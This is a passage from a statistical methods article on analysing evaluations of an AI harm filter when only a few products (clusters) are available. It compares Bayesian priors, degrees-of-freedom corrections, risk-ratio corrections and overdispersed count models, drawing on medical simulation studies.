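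Keeping the full model has an advantage when events are rare. Hanada and Sugimoto reanalysed seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, six of which had no infections among people who kept their distance. A standard meta-analysis, which had to adjust the zero counts, gave a log odds ratio of −1.8. The GLMM gave −5.1, with an uncorrected interval of −14.3 to −0.9. The Bartlett correction widened the interval to between −17.7 and −0.004, which only just excludes zero.

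### Power and covariates

Critics object that these methods waste information. In simulations by Thompson and colleagues, the t-test on cluster summaries lost much power only when cluster sizes varied widely. Permutation tests can lose much more. With three products per arm, a 5% permutation test can never reject. Suppose there are four per arm, with 500 prompts in each product, a τ² of 0.17, and a filter that halves the odds of harm from a 10% baseline. The t-test detects the effect about 45% of the time and the permutation test about 31%. Much of the difference arises because the permutation test can reject only at its smallest possible p-value, which makes it in effect a 2.9% test. With five per arm, it can reject at 12/252, or 4.8%, so this disadvantage nearly disappears.

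Analysts can adjust for covariates before they reduce each cluster to a single number, which answers the second objection, that this approach leaves no room for them. They fit an ordinary regression to the individual prompts with the covariates but without the filter, calculate how many harmful responses it predicts for each product, and run the t-test on the log ratios of observed to predicted counts. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) describes a related approach that repeatedly flips the signs of whole clusters' regression residuals. The within-cluster test of Cai and colleagues uses a separate regression for each cluster, which can include covariates whose coefficients differ between clusters. Adjustment is less necessary when an evaluator runs the same prompts in every product, because prompt length and type of harm are then identical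 across products.

A linear regression on the cluster summaries can include covariates that describe whole products, such as whether a product can browse the web. In simulated trials with two strata and continuous outcomes, *Performance of methods for analyzing continuous data from stratified cluster randomized trials* found that this regression kept its error rate near 5% even with six clusters per stratum, while GEE and meta-regression exceeded 10%. However, each such covariate uses up a degree of freedom. With six products, one covariate leaves three degrees of freedom and raises the cut-off from 2.776 to 3.182, and a second leaves two and raises it to 4.303.

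A mixed model is limited by the same shortage of clusters. Qiu and colleagues found that no model-based test performed uniformly well once the models adjusted for five covariates, according to a CTN Library summary of research connected with the PROUD trial.

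## The case for a Bayesian hierarchical model

A Bayesian hierarchical model is another way to handle the rough estimate of τ that five or six products give, according to its supporters. The analyst keeps the same GLMM but gives every unknown quantity a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior for τ and carries the remaining uncertainty about τ into the conclusion about the filter.

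### Averaging over the variance between clusters

Instead of plugging in one estimate of τ, a Bayesian fit produces a posterior, the distribution of the filter's effect after the data have updated the prior:

p(β₁ | data) = ∫ p(β₁ | τ, data) × p(τ | data) dτ

For six large products, half with the filter, the first factor is a normal curve centred on the observed difference, with a standard deviation of 0.82τ. The second factor is the weight given to each value of τ. Because the curve widens as τ grows, the weighted average over τ has heavier tails than any single normal curve, as a t distribution does.

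If the prior density of τ is proportional to 1/τ and the prior for β₁ is flat, the posterior for β₁ is a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. The 95% credible interval, which contains the effect with 95% posterior probability, is then identical to the interval from the t-test on the cluster summaries (0.16 to 1.52 for the six products in the whole-cluster test).

The same averaging works in a within-cluster design, with ω in place of τ. It also avoids the problem of a zero variance estimate, because the posterior gives probability to a range of variances even when the data are compatible with zero.

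### What a prior implies about the products

A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. Its scale sets how quickly large values of τ become implausible. A half-t prior has the same shape with heavier tails, and the half-Cauchy is the heaviest-tailed version in common use. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general, but a half-t prior when there are few groups. He also warns of serious problems with the inverse-gamma priors that analysts had used as supposedly neutral choices. In simulations reported in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors, with similar coverage and wider intervals.

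τ is easier to judge as a ratio of odds: the central 95% of products span a factor of exp(3.92τ) in their odds of harm. At τ = 0.41, the value used in earlier examples, the factor is 5. At τ = 1 it is 50, so if a typical product has a 10% rate of harmful responses, the central 95% range from about 1.5% to 44%. The table shows what five priors imply and the results under each for the six products. The observed spread of the six log odds is taken as the true spread, because sampling error is small with 500 prompts per product.

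| Prior on τ | Median τ (spread in odds) | 95% upper limit for τ (spread in odds) | 95% interval for the filter's odds ratio | Probability that the filter increases harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 (1.3-fold) | 0.20 (2.2-fold) | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.3% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 (3.8-fold) | 0.98 (47-fold) | 0.19 to 1.27 | 6% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.50 (7-fold) | 6.4 (over a billion-fold) | 0.17 to 1.41 | 7% |
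| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 (14-fold) | 1.96 (2,200-fold) | 0.15 to 1.57 | 9% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 50 (impossibly large) | 95 (impossibly large) | 0.11 to 2.17 | 11% |

The half-Cauchy prior allows absurd values of τ, yet its interval is only slightly wider than the half-normal's at the same scale, because data from six products are enough to rule out the extremes. The uniform prior widens the interval more, because it gives a t distribution with K − 3 degrees of freedom and a larger standard error. With four products, its interval is about four times as wide as the t-test's.

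*Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes half-normal and half-Cauchy priors with scale 0.5 as reasonable for log odds ratios. Those priors are for the variation in a treatment's effect between studies, which corresponds to ω. Baseline rates can vary much more than effects, so a prior for τ in a whole-cluster test may need a larger scale.

### HiBayES and the meaning of "low data"

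Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), software for this kind of analysis. It fits hierarchical GLMMs to evaluation results, with random effects for levels such as models, benchmarks and tasks, much as NIST's models use random effects for questions. Partial pooling in these GLMMs moves each cluster's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the cluster has few data.

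Their basic model treats the number of correct answers as binomial. For agents they prefer a beta-binomial model, which gives each set of repeated attempts its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, the agents usually either passed or failed all their attempts at a task. The beta-binomial model predicted such results better than the binomial one, according to a criterion that estimates accuracy on new data.

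Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas they put the minimum for t-tests at roughly 20 to 30 per group. A data point here is a response, not a cluster. Their low-data example has only 10 attempts per task and model, but it covers 165 tasks and 11,650 results. Their other examples do have very few clusters, since they use two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, but each benchmark has 257 to 3,498 questions. All the examples use real results whose true values are unknown, so they can't show how often the intervals contain the true value.

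The comparisons with conventional methods also give the Bayesian model less support than they appear to. In one example, ordinary t-tests and the Bayesian model found similar differences between two language models. In another, Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and may encourage overconfidence, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. The language model they tested answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly, which gives an ordinary 95% interval of 44% to 50%, close to the Bayesian interval of 44% to 49%.

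HiBayES also treats two models as equivalent when one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other. An evaluator with few clusters shouldn't use this rule to conclude that a filter does nothing, because too little data can make one interval wide enough to contain the other.

### Few questions are a different problem from few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred data points shouldn't use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which take the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions, generating 200 datasets of each size for each of 100 randomly drawn true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The intervals also fail when a model gets every question right or a product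 gives no harmful responses, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

For independent questions, a simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a standard non-Bayesian method for proportions, both worked well. Neither solves the problem of having few clusters. The company's 3,000 prompts are well above a few hundred, but they come from only six products.

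Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. Each cluster had its own accuracy θₜ, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),  with d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

A large d makes the clusters alike. Of the methods compared in the simulation, only a Bayesian model with this structure had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, the method Miller recommends, had coverage that was too low in small samples. The results are reported by number of questions rather than number of clusters, so they don't establish how many products an evaluator needs. The simulation also estimates one model's average accuracy, not the effect of a mitigation.

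The main simulations favour the Bayesian method by design. If the true values come from the prior that the analysis uses, a 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the clustered simulation with accuracies from other distributions and with fixed accuracies, and coverage stayed close to the nominal level. This is better evidence, but in the fixed-accuracy runs they still drew d, which controls the variation between clusters, from the gamma distribution that the analysis assumed. They therefore didn't test the effect of a wrong prior for that variation, and this prior matters most when there are few clusters.

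The prior for d in the published code would be a poor fit for the six products. In this model the ICC is 1/(1 + d), so the prior's median ICC is 0.59, and an ICC below 0.1 has a prior probability of about 1 in 8,000. The products in the earlier examples have an ICC of about 0.015. An evaluator needs to change this prior before reusing the code for such products.

### When the prior decides the result

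Critics object that with so few clusters, the analyst's assumption can determine the conclusion. In the first row of the table, a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 turns an inconclusive comparison into strong evidence that the filter works. This prior allows for little variation between products, so the model attributes most of the gap between the two groups to the filter.

Luettgau and colleagues use a prior with this scale for several standard deviations in their examples and describe their priors as mildly informative. In their first example, the coding and reasoning scores were 47% and 84%, a gap of 1.8 in log odds, even though the prior put 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2. Thousands of answers determined those two scores regardless of the prior. In a whole-cluster test, extra prompts can't overcome the prior in this way, because τ itself sets the width of the interval.

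*Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* (Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes, 2020) found smaller shifts when it reanalysed real data from three trials of a treatment for a rare nerve disease, with 36 patients in all. The probability that the treatment helped was 97% with a half-normal prior of scale 1 and 93% with a wider prior, and the estimated effect hardly changed.

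The second part of the objection is that a 95% credible interval doesn't guarantee a 5% type I error rate. Its 95% coverage is an average over the prior for τ, so the error rate at a particular true τ may be higher or lower than 5%. The calculation below gives approximate error rates for a whole-cluster test with six products, very many prompts in each and a filter that has no effect. The analyst claims an effect whenever the 95% credible interval excludes an odds ratio of 1.

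| Prior on τ | Error rate if τ is 0.41 | Error rate if τ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 23% | 42% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 3% | 5.5% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 2% | 2% |

A prior that is too narrow can give a higher error rate than the uncorrected maximum-likelihood Wald test, which has an error rate of 18.5% here. If the prior is too wide, the model produces few false positives but misses more real effects.

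### Simulations with ten or fewer clusters

Most of the relevant simulations come from medicine, and they resemble within-cluster tests because every study or hospital has both treated and untreated patients. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, simulated meta-analyses of 2, 3, 5 and 10 studies with a binary outcome and no treatment effect. When effects varied between studies, intervals with a normal cut-off mostly had less than 95% coverage. Bayesian intervals with half-normal priors of scale 0.5 and 1 did better except in some cases of very large variation, and they were usually narrower than intervals with a t-based correction. In the most extreme cases, coverage fell as low as 40% for both Bayesian and conventional methods. Seide and colleagues used a normal model for each study's log odds ratio, so their Bayesian results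 don't test a GLMM directly.

Pateras and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic model to simulated sets of 2, 4 and 6 small trials with rare events, and compared 12 priors. The half-normal prior of scale 1 gave intervals that were too wide when effects varied little across trials and too narrow when their standard deviation was 1. Priors that favoured very large values gave intervals that were too wide and exaggerated the treatment effect. A uniform prior on log(τ²) between −10 and 10, which concentrates on small values but allows large ones, gave the most reliable coverage. The trials had at most 50 patients per arm, and many arms had no events, so this ranking may not hold for products with hundreds of prompts.

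*Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* (Pedroza and Truong, 2017) simulated a binary outcome in 4, 10 and 30 hospitals, with an average of 10 to 50 patients in each. With a half-normal prior of scale 1 on the variation between hospitals, the Bayesian model's coverage was above 95% in samples of up to about 200 patients and close to 95% in larger ones, including samples from ten hospitals. The model also estimated the variation between hospitals accurately, while the ordinary GLMMs consistently underestimated it. But the treatment worked equally well in every hospital, so differences between hospitals largely cancelled out, and the simulation doesn't show what happens when a filter's effect varies. It also doesn't measure type I error, because the true effect was never zero.

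Supporters of the Bayesian approach answer the objection by checking the prior instead of defending a single choice. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, for example, uses a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with a half-normal of scale 1 and two half-Cauchy priors. A company can do the same and also simulate its own design, with its own number of products and prompts, over every value of τ that it can't rule out. Harm rates from its older products can help set that range. The company should fix the prior before seeing the results, because an analyst who chooses afterwards could pick the one prior in the first table that favours the filter. With any of the other four, the interval for the six products includes an odds ratio of 1.

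## Which corrected tests hold their error rate for binary outcomes

Three simulation studies have measured the error rates of corrected tests for yes-or-no outcomes in whole-cluster designs. Their recommendations seem to conflict:

| | Li and Redden | Thompson and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 10, 20, 30 | 8, 12, 20, 30 | 10, 20 |
| Average cluster size | 20, 50, 100 | 10, 50, 1,000 | 50, 100 |
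| Standard deviation of size ÷ mean | 0 to 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.8 | 0, 0.75, 1.5 |
| ICC | 0.001 to 0.1 (outcome scale) | 0.001 to 0.1 (logit scale) | 0.001 to 0.2 (logit scale) |
| Outcome rate | 25% | 10%, 30% | roughly 50%; 8% in an extra run |
| Fitting method | not stated, probably restricted pseudo-likelihood | restricted pseudo-likelihood; adaptive quadrature | maximum likelihood (Laplace) |
| Tests | Wald tests with five DDF rules | t-tests on cluster summaries; Wald tests; GEE | Wald tests and LRTs with four DDF rules |
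| Covariates | none | none | up to six |
| Recommendation | Wald test with between-within DDF | unweighted t-test, or restricted pseudo-likelihood with K − 2 DDF | LRT with between-within DDF and few covariates |

The studies' ICCs are on different scales. An ICC of 0.1 on the logit scale, the highest that Thompson and colleagues used, corresponds to about 0.03 on the outcome scale when the outcome rate is 10%, and to 0.07 when it is 30%. The six products in the running example have an ICC of 0.05 on the logit scale and 0.015 on the outcome scale, which is within the range of all three studies. But none of the studies simulated fewer than eight clusters, so for four or six products the main guide is still the calculation for large, equal clusters.

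### Degrees of freedom

Li and Redden found that the residual and containment rules, which base the DDF on the number of observations, made the Wald test reject too often with fewer than 30 clusters. This happened even when all clusters were the same size, and it got worse as cluster sizes varied more.

Between-within denominator degrees of freedom kept the error rate between 4.4% and 5.6% in most settings, even with only ten clusters. The test was slightly conservative when clusters were equal in size and slightly liberal when the standard deviation of cluster sizes exceeded 80% of the mean.

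The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods rejected too rarely with fewer than 30 clusters. With fewer than 20, the Satterthwaite error rate stayed close to 5% only if the clusters were equal in size, and it dropped sharply as sizes varied. Kenward-Roger was slightly more conservative because it also increases the standard error. Satterthwaite's method has a better record with continuous outcomes. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* (Rezaei-Darzi, Grantham and colleagues, 2025) found that it controlled the error rate well given enough clusters and a correctly specified model.

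Li and Redden report that the ICC made little difference to any of the tests, even at 0.001, which is hard to explain. With ten equal clusters of 100 observations and an ICC of 0.001, a restricted fit often estimates τ² as zero, and a Wald test with 8 DDF should then reject only about 2% of the time. Li and Redden's simulated clusters may have differed more than the stated ICCs suggest, since they give values of τ² from 0.12 to 0.81, whereas the beta distributions they describe would imply about 0.005 to 0.72. Their software may instead have allowed negative variance estimates. Thompson and colleagues describe their fitting methods, so they are a better guide for clusters that hardly differ.

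### Clusters with few events

Thompson and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials per scenario and called a test inflated if it rejected the null hypothesis in more than 6.4% of them and conservative if it did so in less than 3.6%. A test with a true error rate of 5% would fall outside this range by chance in about one scenario in 20. The unweighted t-test on cluster log odds came close to that rate, with 1% of scenarios inflated and 5% conservative.

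The Wald test from restricted pseudo-likelihood with K − 2 DDF was also inflated in only 1% of scenarios, but it was conservative in 42%. The conservatism came mostly from small clusters. With an average of ten observations per cluster, the test's error rate was 3.8% with 30 clusters, 1.9% with 12 and 0.8% with eight. Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger DDF lowered the error rate further.

The error rate is this low mostly because τ² is often estimated as zero, which leaves the standard error at its minimum while the cut-off stays strict. Zero estimates are common in clusters of ten, where sampling noise is much larger than any plausible difference between clusters. If eight clusters didn't differ at all, the error rate would be about 1%, close to the simulated 0.8%.

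This problem can also arise with 500 prompts per product if harmful responses are rare. The sampling variance of a cluster's log odds is roughly 1 divided by the expected number of events. A cluster of ten with a 10% outcome rate has one expected event, and so does a product with 500 prompts and a harmful-response rate of 1 in 500. A restricted fit would probably be too conservative for such products as well, although Thompson and colleagues tested no outcome rate below 10%.

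Models can also fail to converge, meaning the software doesn't settle on an estimate. This happened to up to 10% of the mixed models with eight clusters of ten and a 10% outcome rate. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods*, which simulated only continuous outcomes, warns that binary and count outcomes may behave worse. One reason is separation, which occurs when one condition has no events and the estimated odds ratio tends towards zero or infinity. An evaluator would face this problem if their filter eliminated every harmful response in the sample.

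The shape of the distribution of cluster effects mattered less. Thompson and colleagues drew the effects from normal, uniform and skewed gamma distributions and reached the same findings with all three. They recommend a cluster-level analysis or GEE if the effects are more skewed than the gamma distribution they tested, as they might be if one product is far more dangerous than the rest.

### Maximum-likelihood and restricted fits

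Thompson and colleagues also fitted their models by adaptive quadrature, a maximum-likelihood method, with the same K − 2 DDF. With 1,000 observations per cluster, the standard errors were on average 12% too small with eight clusters and 8% too small with 12. At an ICC of 0.1, the average error rate was about 7%. The calculation for large, equal clusters gives 7.8% for eight clusters and 6.9% for 12, so the downward bias in the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ² is enough to explain the excess over 5%.

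The difference also appears in a reanalysis of a real trial, which tested an electronic medicine box to remind tuberculosis patients to take their drugs. Each arm had nine clusters, averaging 116 patients per cluster. During treatment, 41% of patients with the box missed more than a tenth of their doses, compared with 59% without it. The t-test on cluster summaries and the restricted fit both gave p = 0.013, while quadrature gave p = 0.009 with the same 16 DDF. For 18 large clusters, maximum likelihood multiplies the standard error by √(16/18), making it about 6% smaller, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in p-values.

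Qiu and colleagues fitted all their models with lme4's Laplace approximation, which is also a maximum-likelihood method. Their Wald tests therefore used standard errors that were too small, even when the DDF were right. The LRT from the same fit offsets this bias. With six large, equal clusters and cut-offs based on K − 2, the LRT has an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 8.6% for the Wald test.

The recommendations are therefore consistent once we account for the fitting method. Qiu and colleagues favour the LRT over a Wald test with a biased standard error, while Thompson and colleagues favour a Wald test after most of that bias has been removed. Li and Redden don't name their fitting method, but they applied Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger in SAS, where Thompson and colleagues could use those two methods only with restricted pseudo-likelihood. If Li and Redden used it too, their good results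 for the between-within Wald test don't apply to a maximum-likelihood fit. They based their advice against LRTs on earlier literature, since their own simulations included only Wald tests.

An analyst using SAS can fit the model by restricted pseudo-likelihood and apply a Wald test with K − 2 denominator degrees of freedom. For the six products with 500 prompts each and a 10% rate of harm, the test's error rate should be just under 5%. An analyst using lme4, or any other software that fits by maximum likelihood, should instead use the likelihood-ratio test with an F cut-off.

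In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the LRT's error rate was close to 5% with 20 clusters and a logit-scale ICC of 0.01 or more. With ten clusters, the LRT performed well at ICCs of 0.05 and above if the model had few covariates and cluster sizes didn't vary too much, but at an ICC of 0.01 the between-within Wald test was usually closer to 5%. When clusters differ this little, the software often estimates τ² as zero. This lowers both tests' error rates, which offsets some of the Wald test's inflation but can push the LRT's rate too low.

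The tests ranked in much the same order when Qiu and colleagues simulated counts from a Poisson GLMM instead of binary outcomes.

### Power

Thompson and colleagues found that the restricted fit had 2% more power on average than the unweighted t-test, even though conservative tests like it usually have less power. Their comparison left out the scenarios with ten observations per cluster and a 10% outcome rate, where the t-test's estimates were biased. The restricted fit's advantage depended on unequal cluster sizes. It was only 2% when the standard deviation of cluster sizes was half the mean, and it grew as sizes varied more.

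The gap narrowed with fewer clusters, and also with a higher ICC, which makes a small cluster nearly as informative as a large one.

GEE had 3% less power than the t-test on average, with 8% more at an ICC of 0.001 and 10% less at 0.1. The version tested here uses Fay and Graubard's standard-error correction, and its error rate was inflated in 6% of scenarios, mainly those with large clusters of very unequal size.

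Li and Redden found the between-within DDF rule more powerful than Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger. Their example has ten clusters averaging 100 observations, an ICC of 0.001 and an odds ratio of 1.5. All three methods lost power as cluster sizes became more variable, but Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger lost more. Adding clusters narrowed the gap.

The LRT with an F cut-off has less power than a restricted-likelihood Wald test when there are very few clusters. Suppose a filter halves the odds of harm from a 10% baseline, τ² is 0.17 and each of six products has 500 prompts. The Wald test would detect the effect about 32% of the time and the LRT about 23%, so six products are too few for either test to detect it reliably. With ten products, the two tests have nearly the same cut-off on the t scale (2.31 and 2.37), so the difference in power is small.

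### Covariates and unequal clusters

Each covariate that describes a whole product, such as whether it can browse the web, makes the maximum-likelihood bias worse. With ten large clusters, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by 10 no matter how many coefficients the model has. The correct divisor is 8 without covariates, 7 with one and 6 with two. Repeating the large-cluster calculation with these divisors gives the following error rates:

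| Cluster-level covariates | DDF | Maximum-likelihood Wald test | LRT, F cut-off | Restricted-likelihood Wald test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7 | 8.8% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 10.7% | 6.8% | 5.0% |

With 20 clusters and two such covariates, the error rate is 7.6% for the Wald test and 6.2% for the LRT. Covariates that describe individual prompts hardly change these rates, because they use up little of the information about differences between products.

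In their more demanding simulations, Qiu and colleagues fitted models with four individual-level covariates and two cluster-level ones. With 20 clusters, the LRT still had an error rate close to 5% when the ICC was 0.01 or more. With ten clusters, the best test depended on the scenario. The two versions of the between-within rule now gave very different cut-offs. Subtracting every coefficient leaves 2 DDF, which gives a cut-off of 4.30, while subtracting only the cluster-level coefficients leaves 6 DDF and gives a cut-off of 2.45.

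At an ICC of 0.01, the Wald test with 6 DDF was usually among the best. At higher ICCs, the LRT with 6 DDF had the error rate closest to 5% when cluster sizes were equal or moderately variable. When the standard deviation of cluster sizes was 1.5 times their mean, the Wald test with 2 DDF came closest, and most of the other tests rejected too often. The 2-DDF Wald test probably does well there because its very strict cut-off happens to offset a standard error that is much too small, so this result is a poor reason to rely on it elsewhere.

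Another set of simulations had a rarer outcome, at about 8%, and weaker covariates. With ten clusters averaging 50 observations and an ICC of 0.01, both between-within rules were too conservative, and the uncorrected rules had error rates closest to 5%. An analyst would need to know the ICC in advance to take advantage of this, and Qiu and colleagues point out that estimates from earlier studies and baseline data are often highly variable. They advise limiting covariates to two degrees of freedom in the primary analysis and treating models with more covariates as secondary analyses. They also encourage statisticians to simulate their own trial before choosing a test.

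Qiu and colleagues' reanalysis of PROUD, the trial of opioid-addiction care in 12 clinics, shows why the ICC is hard to use as a guide to choosing the DDF. With adjustment only for the baseline outcome, the LRT gave p = 0.051 with residual DDF and 0.079 with between-within DDF. The estimated ICC was almost zero, which they say suggests the uncorrected DDF may be appropriate.

But an estimate of zero can easily occur with 12 clinics even when they really differ. Suppose the clinics had equal numbers of patients and a true ICC of 0.005 on the outcome scale. Clustering would then increase the variance of an average by about 80%, yet maximum likelihood would estimate τ² as zero in nearly a quarter of trials. The larger p-value is therefore safer to report. The choice didn't matter for the trial's count outcome, days of acute care, where every test gave a p-value above 0.6.

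Qiu and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood fit throughout, so their limit on covariates may be stricter than a restricted fit needs. The 5.0% column in the table suggests this for large clusters of equal size. However, Li and Redden did not simulate covariates, and neither did Thompson and colleagues, who caution that cluster-level covariates may affect all the methods they compared.

### Comparing effects between groups of prompts

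Evaluators often want to know whether a filter works better for some types of request than for others, such as requests about weapons or hacking. The usual test is a regression with an interaction between the filter and the type of request. *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2026) examines this test in whole-cluster designs and finds that correcting the DDF is not enough to control the type I error rate if the model leaves out a source of variation between clusters.

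A random intercept for each product assumes that a product's unusual baseline raises or lowers the odds of harm equally for both types of request. But one product's system prompt may make the language model cautious about weapons and not about hacking. To allow for this, the mixed model needs a random slope for the type of request, which gives each product its own difference between the two types. Without the slope, the analysis treats hundreds of prompts as independent evidence about that difference, even though the data cover only a few products.

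The paper simulated 12 clusters with two subgroups in each, real variation of this kind and no true interaction. It fitted the models by maximum likelihood and tried several small-sample corrections. The error rates for binary outcomes were:

| Analysis | 100 observations per cluster | 25 to 300 observations per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercept only | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Random intercept and slope | 6.0% | 6.8% |
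| Slope dropped if its fit was singular | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| GEE, Fay-Graubard correction | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The paper reports whichever correction performed best in each setting, so its error rates for the mixed models are best-case figures. Even with the best correction, the intercept-only model had an error rate of at least 13.8%.

Between 17% and 24% of the fits that included the slope were singular, meaning that the software estimated a variance as zero or two random effects as perfectly correlated. A common response is to refit the model without the slope, but this brings back much of the excess error, as the third row shows. When the slope did not vary across the simulated clusters, the model that included it had an error rate of 4.1%, the same as the simpler model, but less power to detect a real interaction. An evaluator who plans to compare types of prompt should therefore include the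 slope from the start and keep it even if its estimated variance is zero.

### Risk ratios and risk differences

The tests so far concern odds ratios, but a company may prefer to report that a filter cut the rate of harmful responses from 11% to 6%, which is a risk ratio of 0.55 or a risk difference of −5 percentage points. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026) notes that most evaluations of small-sample corrections used odds ratios, so there is little empirical support for recommending a particular correction for risk ratios or risk differences.

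Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025) address part of this gap in *Getting it right*. They used GEE, which estimates population averages, and simulated 10 to 50 clusters of 10 to 100 observations, with outcome rates from 2% to 50% and outcome-scale ICCs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They compared five corrections to the standard error, always using a t distribution with K − 2 DDF.

The Kauermann and Carroll (KC) correction usually gave error rates closest to 5%, while the others tended to be conservative. In a balanced test, KC divides each squared residual by 1 − 2/K, which multiplies the variance by 1.5 for six products. The same factor converts the maximum-likelihood variance into the restricted one. The Mancl and DeRouen (MD) correction is conservative because it applies this factor twice. For risk differences with large, equal clusters, KC gives an error rate of 5%, whereas MD gives 2.7% with six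 clusters and 3.3% with ten.

For the six products in the whole-cluster test, the risk difference is −5 points and the uncorrected standard error is 2.2, which gives p = 0.02 with a normal cut-off. KC raises the standard error to 2.7, and with 4 DDF the p-value becomes 0.14. An ordinary t-test on the six percentages gives the same answer. With MD, the standard error is 3.3 and the p-value is 0.21.

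Sun and colleagues also analysed 255 patients in ten villages from a trial of stroke care in China. The outcome was slow performance on a walking test, which was less common in the villages that received the programme. The KC correction raised the p-value from 0.035 to 0.052 for the risk ratio of 0.63, and from 0.040 to 0.059 for the risk difference of −18 points. The tests used 8 DDF with and without the correction, so the changes come entirely from the standard error.

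Error rates were hardest to control when outcomes were rare. KC kept the error rate near 5% when the ICC was low, but for risk ratios at ICCs of 0.05 and above, nearly all the corrections could reject far too often. Sun and colleagues recommend a more conservative correction such as MD in those cases. They also prefer MD for risk ratios when outcomes are rare and clusters are large, or when the standard deviation of cluster sizes equals the mean.

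With outcome rates of 5% or less, fewer than 60% of the binomial and Poisson models for risk differences converged, compared with more than 67% of the models that treated the outcome as normally distributed. A t-test on the products' percentages avoids this problem because it requires no iterative fitting. But if most products have no harmful responses, the percentages vary too little to give a reliable standard error, and a small p-value is weak evidence of an effect.

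## What is known for count outcomes

A yes-or-no outcome treats an agent run with one policy violation the same as a run with twenty. Companies therefore often record counts, such as violations per agent run, incidents per million conversations or user reports per week. Before choosing a small-sample correction, the analyst has to account for exposure (how many runs, conversations or weeks each count covers) and for any variation beyond what a Poisson model allows.

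### Exposure offsets

Suppose product A had 12 incidents in 4 million conversations without the filter, and product D had 9 incidents in 1.5 million with it. D had fewer incidents but twice the rate, at 6 per million compared with 3. The Poisson model handles this with an offset, which is the log of the exposure, added to the equation with its coefficient fixed at 1:

log 12 = log 4 + log 3

log 9 = log 1.5 + log 6

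The product with the filter had 9 incidents over 1.5 units of exposure, and the other product had 12 over 4 units, so the offsets are log 1.5 and log 4. After subtracting the offsets, the log rates differ by log 6 − log 3, or 0.69, which is a rate ratio of 2. Without the offset, the analyst would get a ratio of 9/12 and report 25% fewer incidents in the product with the filter.

Exposure should cover only the time when an incident could happen. In *Repeat Ivermectin Mass Drug Administrations for Malaria Control II*, Foy, Some and colleagues (2023) planned to use each child's time under observation as the offset for a malaria trial in 14 villages. They planned a second analysis that excluded the 14 days after each treated episode, because treatment affects the risk of another episode.

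A mitigation can also change the exposure. Suppose agents average 1 violation per 50-step run without the filter. With it, they average 0.6 violations per 20-step run, because the filter ends many runs early. Violations per run fall by 40%, but violations per step rise by 50%. The company should decide before the test which rate matters.

### Variation beyond the Poisson model

If agent runs average 0.5 violations, a Poisson model assumes that the variance is also 0.5. If the variance is actually 2, the counts are overdispersed, and the true standard error of an average over runs is twice the Poisson one. EJP RD's *Statistical Methodology for Very Small (and Very Large) Studies* (2024), from a European research programme on rare diseases, gives an example from epilepsy data in which Poisson and negative binomial models had almost the same intercept for the placebo group (1.27 and 1.26) but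 standard errors of 0.042 and 0.112.

A cut-off based on the number of clusters doesn't fix this problem. Suppose six products each have 500 runs with the filter and 500 without, the filter does nothing, and the counts have the mean and variance above. A Poisson GLMM with only a random intercept gives the log rate ratio a standard error of 0.037, but the correct value is 0.073. The test then rejects 33% of the time with the normal cut-off and 20% with a t cut-off based on 5 degrees of freedom.

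A whole-cluster test is better protected against noise beyond what the Poisson model allows. If the model has no covariates that vary between runs, the Poisson likelihood depends on a product's runs only through their total count and total exposure. Extra noise in the totals then looks like variation between products and raises the estimate of τ². When products have similar exposure, the standard error is about right, although the estimate of τ² includes this noise as well as real differences between products.

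The negative binomial model allows for overdispersion with a gamma-distributed factor for each run. The alternative is an observation-level random effect, a normal deviation with variance σ² that the model adds to each run's log rate, which makes the factor lognormal. In place of the negative binomial variance of m + m²/φ, runs with an average count of m then have a variance of:

m + m² × [exp(σ²) − 1]

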